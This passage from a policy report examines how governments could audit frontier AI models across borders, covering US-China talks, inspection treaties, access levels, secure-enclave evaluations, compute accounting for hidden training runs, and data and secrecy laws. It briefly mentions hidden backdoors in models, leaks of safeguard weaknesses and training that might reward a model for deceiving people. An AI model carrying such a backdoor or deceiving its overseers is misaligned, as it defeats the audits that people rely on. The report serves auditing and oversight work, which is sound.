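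In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This would be useful, but sharing methods is the form of cooperation that needs the least trust, because American officials could learn how Chinese institutes test models without testing a Chinese model themselves.

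On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made a more specific agreement, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Rediff's account of the Chinese statement contains only Xi's general remark about human control. If the two leaders made such a promise, neither has an agreed way to check that the other is keeping it.

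Coverage of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or any discussion of inspections. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Would inspectors steal the models?

Unlike a missile inspector, who cannot take the missile home, someone with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the entire product. American officials already worry about Chinese spies in the AI industry. A president who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres around the time of the Shenzhen meeting would have had a hard time in Congress.

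Companies may object as strongly as governments. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

Supporters reply that inspectors do not need a model's weights for every task. They can count chips, check cameras and measure power use without reading any code. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would report only what was relevant to the treaty. Even so, Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

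The reply is convincing for a chip count, but inspectors cannot tell from one whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer tested it honestly. To check that, they would need much more access to the code and weights, unless researchers perfect methods that reveal little to the inspector. The visits that rivals could accept most easily would therefore provide only a small part of an audit.

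Military data centres are a particular problem because a government that wanted to hide a training run would probably put it in one. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, since no army wants foreign inspectors walking around its computers. Exempting military sites from the treaty could cause inspectors to miss the most important violations, but including them might lead generals on both sides to stop their governments from signing.

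### Could a treaty come in time?

Inspection treaties have usually taken many years. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it took effect five years later. AI developers release new models every few months, so a treaty based on today's chips and training methods could be obsolete before inspections began. The technology for inspections also needs time, and Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring features inside chips may take another two to five years.

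Supporters have a good answer to the technical part of this objection. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, because inspectors can already count chips in person. Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

They have a weaker answer to the political part. Baker and colleagues suggest that a frightening event could produce quick cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Ten months after that crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, and so avoided the need for inspectors, whom Moscow did not want to admit.

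The United States and China could start the same way, with a rule covering only data centres too big to hide. Each government could give the other a list of its sites with more than 100,000 chips, and satellites could partly check the list. Each could also allow one visit a year to count the chips at a site the other chooses.

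## Whether auditors can see enough without exposing secrets

An auditor who needs more information than a chip count provides needs closer access to a model's internal workings and training records, but a spy would also learn more from that access. Supporters of home review therefore want to control which foreigners get it, while the EU claims the right to the same access as a developer's employees. Allies could leave the sensitive work to one team, but rivals would struggle to allow such work at all.

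Several arrangements could let an auditor use sensitive material without being able to take it away. Some have worked, though mostly on a small scale.

### What an auditor gains at each depth

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also puts some more generous access in this category, such as a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or a view of the model's written reasoning. The reasoning can help a tester see whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it. But testers cannot try every possible question, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

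Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. A tester might see how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, or retrain it on examples of their own. If a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities may find it on the first attempt. However, researchers have used such probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

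Full white-box access, which lets auditors alter the model's internals, can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning the model misses. It also makes the model easier to reconstruct or steal. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried such access on a closed commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Goodfire's new work at OpenAI may bring more outsiders into that group.

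Training records are sensitive in a different way, because a competitor who saw them in full could copy how the developer chooses and cleans its data. A developer might tell an auditor only which topics it left out of the training data. It could go further and give the proportion of dangerous material, or let the auditor search the data under supervision. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have gone beyond the most basic disclosures.

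One kind of access cannot always replace another. An auditor with the whole dataset could still miss a backdoor that a white-box test would find. Auditors also need enough time, because white-box tests take longer to design. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What could leak

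Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of each kind of access. Their Google-supported report for RUSI draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. The table shows the risks they rated high, meaning that an attack would be much harder without that access.

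| What the auditor can do | What the audit gains | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Proof of particular abilities | Ways around the safeguards |
| Read the model's internals | Signs of hidden behaviour | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change the internals | Abilities that ordinary questions miss | Tampering; removal of safeguards; use of the model for attacks; access that outlasts the audit |
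| See training data and methods | Evidence of what the model learned from | Copying of the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| See internal test results | A check on the company's safety claims | Accidental exposure |
| Use the computing equipment | Evidence of how the system runs | Stolen login details; access that outlasts the audit |

The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, although testers need a limited form of it for retraining. Asking the model questions and reading test results carry the lowest overall risk, but an attacker could still learn from a leaked test report which safeguards had failed.

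These ratings are only indicative, and they cover private evaluators working under contract. They may understate the danger of a cross-border audit in which the auditor works for a foreign government, since Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the main threats for model theft.

A model can leak without espionage. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not get it back. Auditors who work inside the developer's systems have no copy to leak in this way, though they may still take what they learned to their next client.

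### Supervised rooms

A developer can keep its documents on site and bring the auditors to them. It would first check the auditors' backgrounds, then give them a computer with no outside connection and escort them around the building. The auditors would read the records, question staff and write notes, and the developer would check the notes for secrets before the auditors took them off site. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely use document rooms and escorts. Arms inspectors accept similar limits under managed access.

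In a secure reading room, auditors can see original records and follow up on anything odd the same day. They still cannot tell whether someone removed a file before they arrived, and the developer cannot erase what they remember. When the developer checks their notes, it could also cut an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret. A reasonable safeguard is to let auditors dispute redactions publicly, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR does.

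In large audits, auditors may need AI to get through the material, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If they cannot bring their own software into the room, they may have to rely on the developer's AI to read the developer's records.

METR's work at Anthropic and the OpenAI investigation show that outsiders can do useful work on a company's premises. Neither tested security, so they do not show whether a room would stop a trained spy. Using a room is also slow and expensive for a foreign authority, which has to fly its experts to California each time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical systems that work at scale and simpler bureaucratic procedures.

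### Remote sessions in which nothing can be copied

An auditor in Brussels could instead log in to a computer that the developer controls. The developer would turn off downloading, copying and printing, limit the account to the agreed tests, and record everything the auditor did. The account would close automatically when the audit ended. Hurel and colleagues recommend most of these measures, along with physical security keys, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

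The developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools this way while the weights stay on its own servers. An auditor could, for example, send the model a question and see a chart of its activations without receiving the underlying file.

The session log records what the auditor did, which helps the developer investigate a leak, but it would not show the auditor photographing the screen. The log also lets the developer read the test questions, which is why the EU's July rules let the Commission have logging switched off. Alternatively, a third party could hold the log and open it only if a leak is suspected. The auditor, meanwhile, has only the developer's word that the model being tested is the one it plans to sell.

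Some developers have already let outsiders retrain models, change how a model picks its words, or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer evaluators grey-box access now without much security risk.

### Sealed computing environments

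A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read it. Trask and colleagues use an enclave for "double-blind" tests, in which the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them rents a computer with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
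2. As each layer of software loads, the computer makes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes using a secret that its manufacturer built in, and both parties compare them with the ones they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the scoring code. They can practise on a dummy model first.
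4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages if the software confirms that those passages use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they have agreed on, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this, tried an early version in 2024 with Britain's AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small experiment that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The tester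 could see the model's design, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit.

The next pilots used real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's proprietary models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, went first, using questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves.

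Singapore's AI safety institute then tested a foreign company's model with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Neither side handed over its secrets, so the test was close to what a cross-border agreement would need. OpenMined published no scores, so outsiders learned that the method can work but not how safe the model was.

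The protection also had gaps. Google could not practically rebuild its code from open-source parts for the pilot, so AVERI could not check all of it, a limit that Google disclosed and AVERI accepted. Enclaves normally protect their users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker conspire against them. But Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the report on the software, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. A foreign government could reduce this problem by insisting on another company's cloud.

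Model size is another limit. The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and would need at least ten such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to large groups of chips, but the timing of messages between chips might then leak information about the model. Anthropic noted, when describing its own plans for protected computing, that not all AI chips fully supported it yet.

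An enclave alone also does not show that the uploaded weights are the ones customers will use. The developer could deposit a hash of the uploaded weights and later let an auditor compare it with a hash of the weights on its commercial servers. This would help auditors detect late changes like the one to GPT-5.5.

Hiding the test from the developer can worry the developer's home government. If a foreign institute asked for working attack code inside an enclave, American officials might never find out. The parties could agree to release only total scores, but testers would then lose the full record of an agent's steps. Between rivals, the hardware is also a problem because the chips in these pilots came from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. All three are American companies, and Beijing might suspect that they would help Washington read its test questions.

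The US government is interested in the method too. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop confidential evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

### Hashed training records

Developers could use hashes to let auditors detect later changes to training records. After each day of training, a developer would hash that day's logs, data lists and saved model versions and send the hashes to a third party, who could not read the files from them. An auditor who later received a file could hash it again, and a match with the original hash would show that nobody had changed the file since the developer sent the hash.

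Rivals could probably accept sharing hashes of training logs, because a hash reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. But auditors cannot tell from a hash whether the log was accurate when the developer wrote it, or whether the developer recorded every training run.

Auditors could test whether a log is accurate by starting from one saved version of the model, repeating the training the log describes, and checking whether the result matches the next saved version. The result might differ slightly even if the log is accurate, because large groups of chips do not always add and round numbers in the same order. The two sides would have to agree in advance how much difference to allow. The auditors would also need to use the weights, code and data, so they would have to work on the developer's machines or in a sealed environment.

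The OpenMined pilots used hashes to check software, and the 2024 pilot also gave participants a shared log of their actions. None of the pilots tested this method on the records of a training run.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the model. The auditor can therefore estimate the total:

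6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they do 8 × 10^18 a second, so the run should take 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. The auditor can work this out without seeing the weights or any of the training text.

But the site logs show that the chips ran at full load for 90 days. That leaves about 38 days of computing unexplained, or 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which would be enough to train a second model of the same size on nearly 11 trillion tokens.

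There may be an innocent explanation:

| Possible explanation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The chips ran more slowly than the auditor assumed | At 2.3 × 10^14 operations a second, the declared run takes all 90 days |
| The software repeated some calculations to save memory | At eight operations instead of six, the run takes about 69 days |
| Crashes destroyed a tenth of the work | The run takes about six days longer |
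| The chips also did trial runs, later training, safety tests or work for customers | This could fill any part of the gap |

The speed of the chips is the weakest part of the estimate. A chip waiting for data can look busy in a site log, so "full load" does not mean it did useful work the whole time. The auditor should first ask for the number of tokens the run processed per second, which the developer's own logs should show.

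The auditor should also ask whether the model uses all its parameters for each token, since many models use only some. If this one used 40 billion per token, the run would need only about five days, and the gap would grow to 85 days.

Next, the auditor should ask for a list of every job run on the site during the 90 days, showing each job's start time, end time and number of chips. The developer can replace project names with code numbers. The auditor can then compare the list with the data-centre operator's power and network records, which the developer may find harder to alter.

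Suppose these records explain all but five days. Those five days amount to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. If an agreement covered only runs above 10^26 operations, the auditor could reasonably stop there. If the limit were 10^24, the auditor should interview the engineers on duty and ask to see the code for the unexplained jobs.

A match would not prove that the developer was honest. A developer that knew what the site logs contained could declare 26 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and its declaration would fit the 90 days. The auditor could catch this by checking the data inventory or by repeating parts of the training. Suppose the developer had saved 500 versions at equal intervals and falsified 25 of the stretches between them. Repeating 20 of the stretches, chosen at random, would take the whole data centre about two days and give about a 65% chance of catching at least one falsified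 stretch. Repeating 60 would take about six days and raise the chance to 96%.

Even the figures in this calculation can be commercially sensitive, since a rival could learn from them how large the model is and how efficiently the developer trains. An enclave could do the calculation and give the auditor only the number of days that remain unexplained.

### Which questions need deep access

Auditors can answer some useful questions while exposing few secrets. By querying a model, they can prove that it can do a particular dangerous task, and in an enclave they can see how its safeguards respond to secret attacks. They can also check whether a declared training run roughly fits the site's computing capacity, and whether anyone has changed a record since it was deposited. Governments with limited trust in each other could start with these checks, though rivals would first have to agree on chips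 they both trust.

Auditors working in a supervised room can find out whether a company followed its own testing rules or whether its risk report supports its conclusions. They would see sensitive documents but would not need the model weights. Allies could accept this for each other's vetted auditors, with the most dangerous technical details removed from the documents.

It is much harder to establish that a model has no dangerous ability or hidden trigger. Auditors need white-box access to have a good chance of finding either, and they may still miss it. To examine how training shaped the model, they also need the training data and code. In principle, an enclave could run such tests and release only the findings, but the pilots so far have only involved putting questions to a model.

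Enclaves are also awkward for open-ended investigation, because both sides have to approve code before it runs, and an auditor who finds something strange will want to try a series of new tests. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 20 such tests would take about nine hours of joint meetings, even with a tiny public model and everyone available. Until approval becomes faster, investigating the deepest questions will probably require a small team working inside the company. A foreign government would have to get its own people onto that team or rely on the team's report.

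## Which laws stop records and auditors from crossing borders

Even if a developer is willing to let foreign auditors join such a team, showing them a file may break the law. Some of the relevant laws protect people's privacy, while others exist mainly to keep foreign governments out. Audits can go ahead one at a time if companies can satisfy these laws through consent and redaction; otherwise, governments have to agree on terms first.

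### What officials may do on foreign soil

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. States have more freedom to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there, and GCSP's *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024) applies this distinction to digital evidence. The EU can therefore impose legal duties on a San Francisco developer that sells in Europe, but its officials cannot search the developer's office without American consent.

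An invitation from the developer does not replace that consent. Consent probably matters less if the officials come as guests and the company can refuse any request, because they then do little that a private visitor could not. A careful institute would still tell the host government.

A private auditor such as METR normally gets access through a contract and has no public powers. That could change if a regulator sent it to demand answers, as the European Commission might do with the outside experts it appoints. Switzerland makes it a crime for anyone, including a private individual, to carry out an act reserved for a public authority on behalf of a foreign state without permission.

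Remote access is harder to classify, because an official in Brussels can read a file on a server in Texas without leaving the office. Shurson (2025), a law professor at the University of Sussex, writes that states increasingly order service providers to produce data from abroad, which seems to conflict with the old prohibition. She argues that the prohibition should adapt. Norway's Supreme Court has allowed a search that reached data abroad, partly because the target was a Norwegian company with employees in Norway. Not all other countries have accepted this reasoning.

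Article 32 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets police obtain data from another member country if someone with the authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. According to Eurojust's *Trans-border access to stored computer data under Article 32* (2024), this applies only to specific criminal investigations, so it would not cover a routine AI audit. A British tester who logs in to an American developer's server needs the developer's permission and depends on the US government tolerating the test.

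### China's approval rules

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the "competent authorities". Violators risk a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). In the English text on the Cyber Policy Portal, the authorities handle foreign requests under laws and treaties, or under "the principles of equality and reciprocity", so Chinese law already leaves room for a reciprocal arrangement.

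The law does not name the competent authority (Gibson Dunn, 2021), so a company that wants to comply may not know whom to ask. It is also unclear which auditors count as law enforcement. The European Commission probably counts because it can fine developers. The American testing centre, CAISI, is less likely to count because it cannot punish anyone, and a private auditor is less likely still. However, Chinese officials might suspect a private auditor of collecting records for the US government. Article 31 of the same law separately restricts exports of "important data", whoever receives them.

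Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires similar approval before a company gives personal information to foreign authorities. A developer can avoid this rule by removing the personal details, which is easy for a record of chip use but hard for a million chatbot conversations. The developer would still need approval under Article 36, which covers all kinds of data.

China's state-secrets law is the most dangerous of these laws for individuals. According to a Chinese-owned company's account to an EU court, Article 28 forbids companies to disclose state secrets abroad without approval, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to seven years. Redacting the secrets can solve this problem if the foreign auditor trusts whoever redacts them.

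Private audits are still possible in China, but in April 2026 the country tightened its scrutiny of supply-chain questionnaires, audits and site visits. This might apply to inspections of AI chips. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* explains that legitimate audits remain legal if they comply with existing Chinese law.

A Chinese auditor could also conduct the audit inside China and send only the findings abroad. China already has assessors with related experience. Since 20 August, companies that process important data have had to assess their data-security risks at least once a year, and they may hire outsiders to do it. Official commentary mentions AI model training as a change that might call for an extra assessment, according to the National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). But these assessments cover data security, so they would not show a foreign government whether a model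 was dangerous.

### When European and Chinese law collided

Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has already had to choose between two legal systems. In April 2024, European Commission officials inspected its Polish and Dutch offices as part of an investigation into foreign subsidies. They asked for employees' emails from the parent company's servers in China, covering 21 mailboxes according to Nuctech's lawyers, Van Bael & Bellis (2026).

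The two subsidiaries asked the EU General Court to suspend the demands, arguing that complying would force the group to break Chinese law. The court's president refused in an order of August 2024 (*Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission*). He noted that a company would break the Chinese provisions only if it disclosed the data without approval, and Nuctech had not shown that it had applied for approval or that the mailboxes contained state secrets.

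He also held that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use foreign law to resist EU rules. Otherwise they could frustrate an investigation by storing their data outside the EU. AI companies might be tempted to do the same, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes some already arranging their operations to exploit differences between countries' rules.

This order was provisional. At a hearing on the main case in April 2026, Nuctech told the judges that it had given EU officials information "under duress", as MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* reported. The case was still open in June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

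By then the Chinese government had joined the dispute. State Council Decree 835, issued in April 2026, lets the Justice Ministry declare a foreign demand improper and forbid anyone to help carry it out. The ministry used it against the Nuctech investigation on 15 May. On 19 August it used the decree again, against the Commission's investigation into whether Chinese subsidies had helped the retailer JD.com buy the German company Ceconomy, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

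Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* interprets the ban in these notices as covering lawyers, technical staff and service providers as well as the company. *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) adds that anyone who complies with the foreign demand could face fines, limits on doing business with Chinese companies, or a lawsuit in China. A company can apply to the ministry for an exemption. Without one, it cannot expect Beijing's ban to excuse its noncompliance under European law.

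The ban did not stop the JD.com review. The Commission approved the deal with conditions about six and a half months after JD.com notified it, without pausing the timetable to wait for information, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026). If a company withholds evidence, the Commission may decide on the "facts available". The Commission had not published its full decision by late November, so outsiders could not tell how much JD.com had withheld.

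An AI auditor would find missing evidence harder to work around than the Commission did. Geopolitechs recounts that when Chinese banks withheld loan records in an earlier case about coated paper, the Commission estimated the subsidy from outside lending rates. An auditor could not use outside figures to determine whether a developer's training rewarded a model for deceiving people. A regulator could keep the model off the market until the records arrived, but until then it would not know what they contained.

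### Personal data in Europe

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* confirms that the rule covers requests from regulators as well as the police. Companies can still send the data without such an agreement if they pass the two-step test explained in the European Data Protection Board's final *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025).

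Suppose CAISSI asks France's Mistral for the logs of an AI agent that had access to customers' emails. Mistral first needs a lawful basis for disclosing them, such as a legitimate interest in having the agent tested. It then needs a ground for sending them outside Europe, such as a European Commission finding that the destination protects personal data adequately, or binding safeguards that the recipient accepts. The Commission's finding for the United States covers companies that join a special framework, which a government agency cannot join.

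Mistral could also use one of the exceptions for specific situations, such as explicit consent or an important public interest. Asking every customer for consent would be impractical, but consent might work for a few employees who agreed to an interview. These exceptions suit one urgent request better than a monthly audit.

Removing the personal data is often simpler. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so Mistral could send chip-use totals and most test scores. Conversations are harder to anonymise because people may identify themselves by describing their illness, job and home town. The EDPB noted in its consultation draft that Article 48 covers disclosures as well as transfers, so inviting the Americans to read the logs in Paris might not help.

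### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department restricts foreign access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. Its rule (28 CFR Part 202) took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The rule's main restrictions therefore do not apply to British and European auditors.

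The limits depend on the type of data. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* defines health or financial data as "bulk" when it covers more than 10,000 Americans, and precise location data as "bulk" when it covers more than 1,000 devices. The Department adds up what the same recipient gets over 12 months, so a developer would pass the limit if it let a Chinese institute read health conversations from 5,000 American users in March and from 6,000 others in September.

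The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so anonymising the conversations would not avoid it. Viewing counts as access, so showing them on a screen in San Francisco would not avoid it either. The rule excludes information that is lawfully available on open websites, and therefore much of the text that developers collect from the web. A log of private conversations is usually the bigger problem.

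The rule applies to four kinds of commercial arrangement: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. It bans most data brokerage with these countries and allows many of the other arrangements under strict security requirements. An unpaid government inspection might not fit any of the four, but few developers would rely on that without asking the Department first.

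An auditor could also use a licence, or an exemption for transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. Another exemption lets companies send certain patient data to foreign regulators, even in China, when they need approval for a drug or medical device. The rule has no equivalent exemption for AI audits.

The rule binds allies indirectly. American companies that provide bulk data to foreign business partners must forbid them by contract to pass it on to the listed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025). A British auditor with such data could not share it with a Chinese institute, even if the British and Chinese governments had agreed to cooperate.

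### Secrets that belong to someone else

A developer can choose to show an auditor its own trade secrets, subject to export controls, but the auditor also needs permission from any other company whose confidential material is involved. For example, chip-use logs may reveal how a cloud provider designed its network, and a publisher may have licensed its archive for training on condition that only the developer's staff could read it.

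Confidentiality contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires, so a company that receives a binding order may be able to hand over a document it could not have shown to a voluntary auditor. But the exception may not cover orders from a foreign government, and it may require the company to warn the other party first. A developer could avoid this delay by writing an exception for audits into new contracts. For existing contracts, it could ask the other party for a waiver or remove that party's details from the document.

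Employees have less protection when they speak to a foreign official. American law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. An engineer who tells a European auditor about a hidden test result may therefore need the developer's permission, and the developer is least likely to give it when the result is embarrassing.

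### What one regulator may tell another

A regulator that has the evidence may not be free to share it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including source code and trade secrets. Under Article 78(5), as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed sufficiently protective confidentiality arrangements.

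This wording could exclude the most obvious partners, Britain's AISI and CAISSI, because neither regulates developers. The Commission might have to send its findings to another department or get the developer's consent. It could more easily share a version without confidential details, though that would be less useful to another institute.

Similarly, a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. A 2012 law allows the FDA to share trade secrets from drug inspections with foreign governments that can protect them. The FDA signed a confidentiality commitment with its European partners in August 2017, shortly before the two sides began relying on each other's inspections. CAISI would need similar authority, or waivers from developers, to send developers' trade secrets abroad.

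Companies also worry that journalists or competitors will use public-records laws to get information shared with an auditor. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and EU law protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. These laws give developers reasonable protection but no guarantee, and developers must trust a foreign agency or court to apply them. If officials read the files on the developer's premises and take no copies, they have much less to release, although their own notes may count as public records.

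### What lifts each bar

The table lists the legal bars with what they can stop, what would lift them, and what would not be enough.

| Bar | What it can stop | What lifts it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on official acts abroad | Official visits and questioning; the position on remote access is unsettled | The host government's consent; a treaty | The developer's invitation |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Foreign authorities' access to weights, training data and logs in China | Chinese approval, case by case or under a treaty | Removing names |
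| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Foreign authorities' access to personal details in training data, logs and interview notes | Redaction; Chinese approval | Consent from the people concerned |
| China's state-secrets law | Any item containing a state secret, including staff answers | Redaction; Chinese approval | A promise to keep the secret |
| A notice under China's Decree 835 | Any help with the foreign measures it names | An exemption from the Justice Ministry | Working through a lawyer or contractor |
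| GDPR | Transfer of personal data in training data, logs, interview notes and findings | Anonymising; an international agreement; passing the two-step test | A foreign order by itself |
| US bulk-data rule | Access to large sets of Americans' data for six countries | A smaller sample; a licence; an international agreement | Anonymising; viewing on site |
| Trade secrets and contracts | Any item, including model access | A waiver from the secret's owner; redaction; sometimes viewing on site | The developer's consent, if the secret belongs to someone else |
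| Regulators' confidentiality duties | Onward sharing of findings | The company's waiver; redaction; a statutory gateway | An informal understanding between regulators |

### An American auditor seeks records in China

Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a developer in Hangzhou tested its open-weight model for weapons risks as thoroughly as it claims. CAISI can download the model and test it in Washington without China's help. To check the developer's claims, CAISI also needs the training logs and internal test results.

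The developer removes personal details from the logs, which should deal with Article 41. Its lawyers could argue that Article 36 doesn't apply because CAISSI is a testing centre, not a law-enforcement body. But CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American controls on chip exports to China. A log showing which chips trained the model might help Commerce punish the developer's suppliers. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to treat CAISSI's request for the logs as one from law enforcement, and the developer would be wise to get their approval.

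A private American auditor would have a better case under Article 36, although it would still have to avoid state secrets and important data. It could offer to read the logs in Hangzhou and let the developer check its notes. Officials from CAISSI could do the same only if Beijing consented to the visit. Video interviews with engineers might avoid the journey, but they would not protect an engineer who revealed a state secret.

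If Washington instead tried to force the developer's American subsidiary to produce the logs, the Justice Ministry could respond with a notice under Decree 835, as it did to the Commission. Everyone helping with the audit would then need an exemption. Beijing could remove most of these obstacles by approving a clearly described request. It might set conditions on sharing the results with AISI or other allies, so CAISSI would need to ask at the start for permission to share them.

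### A Chinese auditor seeks records in the United States

Suppose an official from a Chinese institute wants to check whether an American developer monitors its agents properly, and the developer agrees to help. The United States has no general counterpart to Article 36, so the developer can hand over some business records without asking the government. For example, a summary of its monitoring rules might contain no controlled technology or personal data.

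More useful records may require other permissions. The developer may need an export licence from Commerce before it shows the official its weights or training code, even if the official views them in San Francisco. The monitoring logs may contain enough users' data to fall under the Justice Department's rule. To avoid that, the developer could share conversations from only a few thousand users, as long as their sensitive data stayed below every limit in the rule and the institute received no more that year.

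The bulk-data rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person, including a temporary visitor. This might help a private Chinese auditor who worked and kept the data there. It would not help an official collecting data for the Chinese government, because the rule directly restricts that government's access. The official would also need a visa, and American consent to question staff as a public authority.

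The cloud provider might still object to releasing its network records, and the developer could not overrule it. A single decision in Washington would achieve less than one in Beijing, because the White House could coordinate the visa and the licences but could not simply waive a private contract.

### Is the law an obstacle or an excuse?

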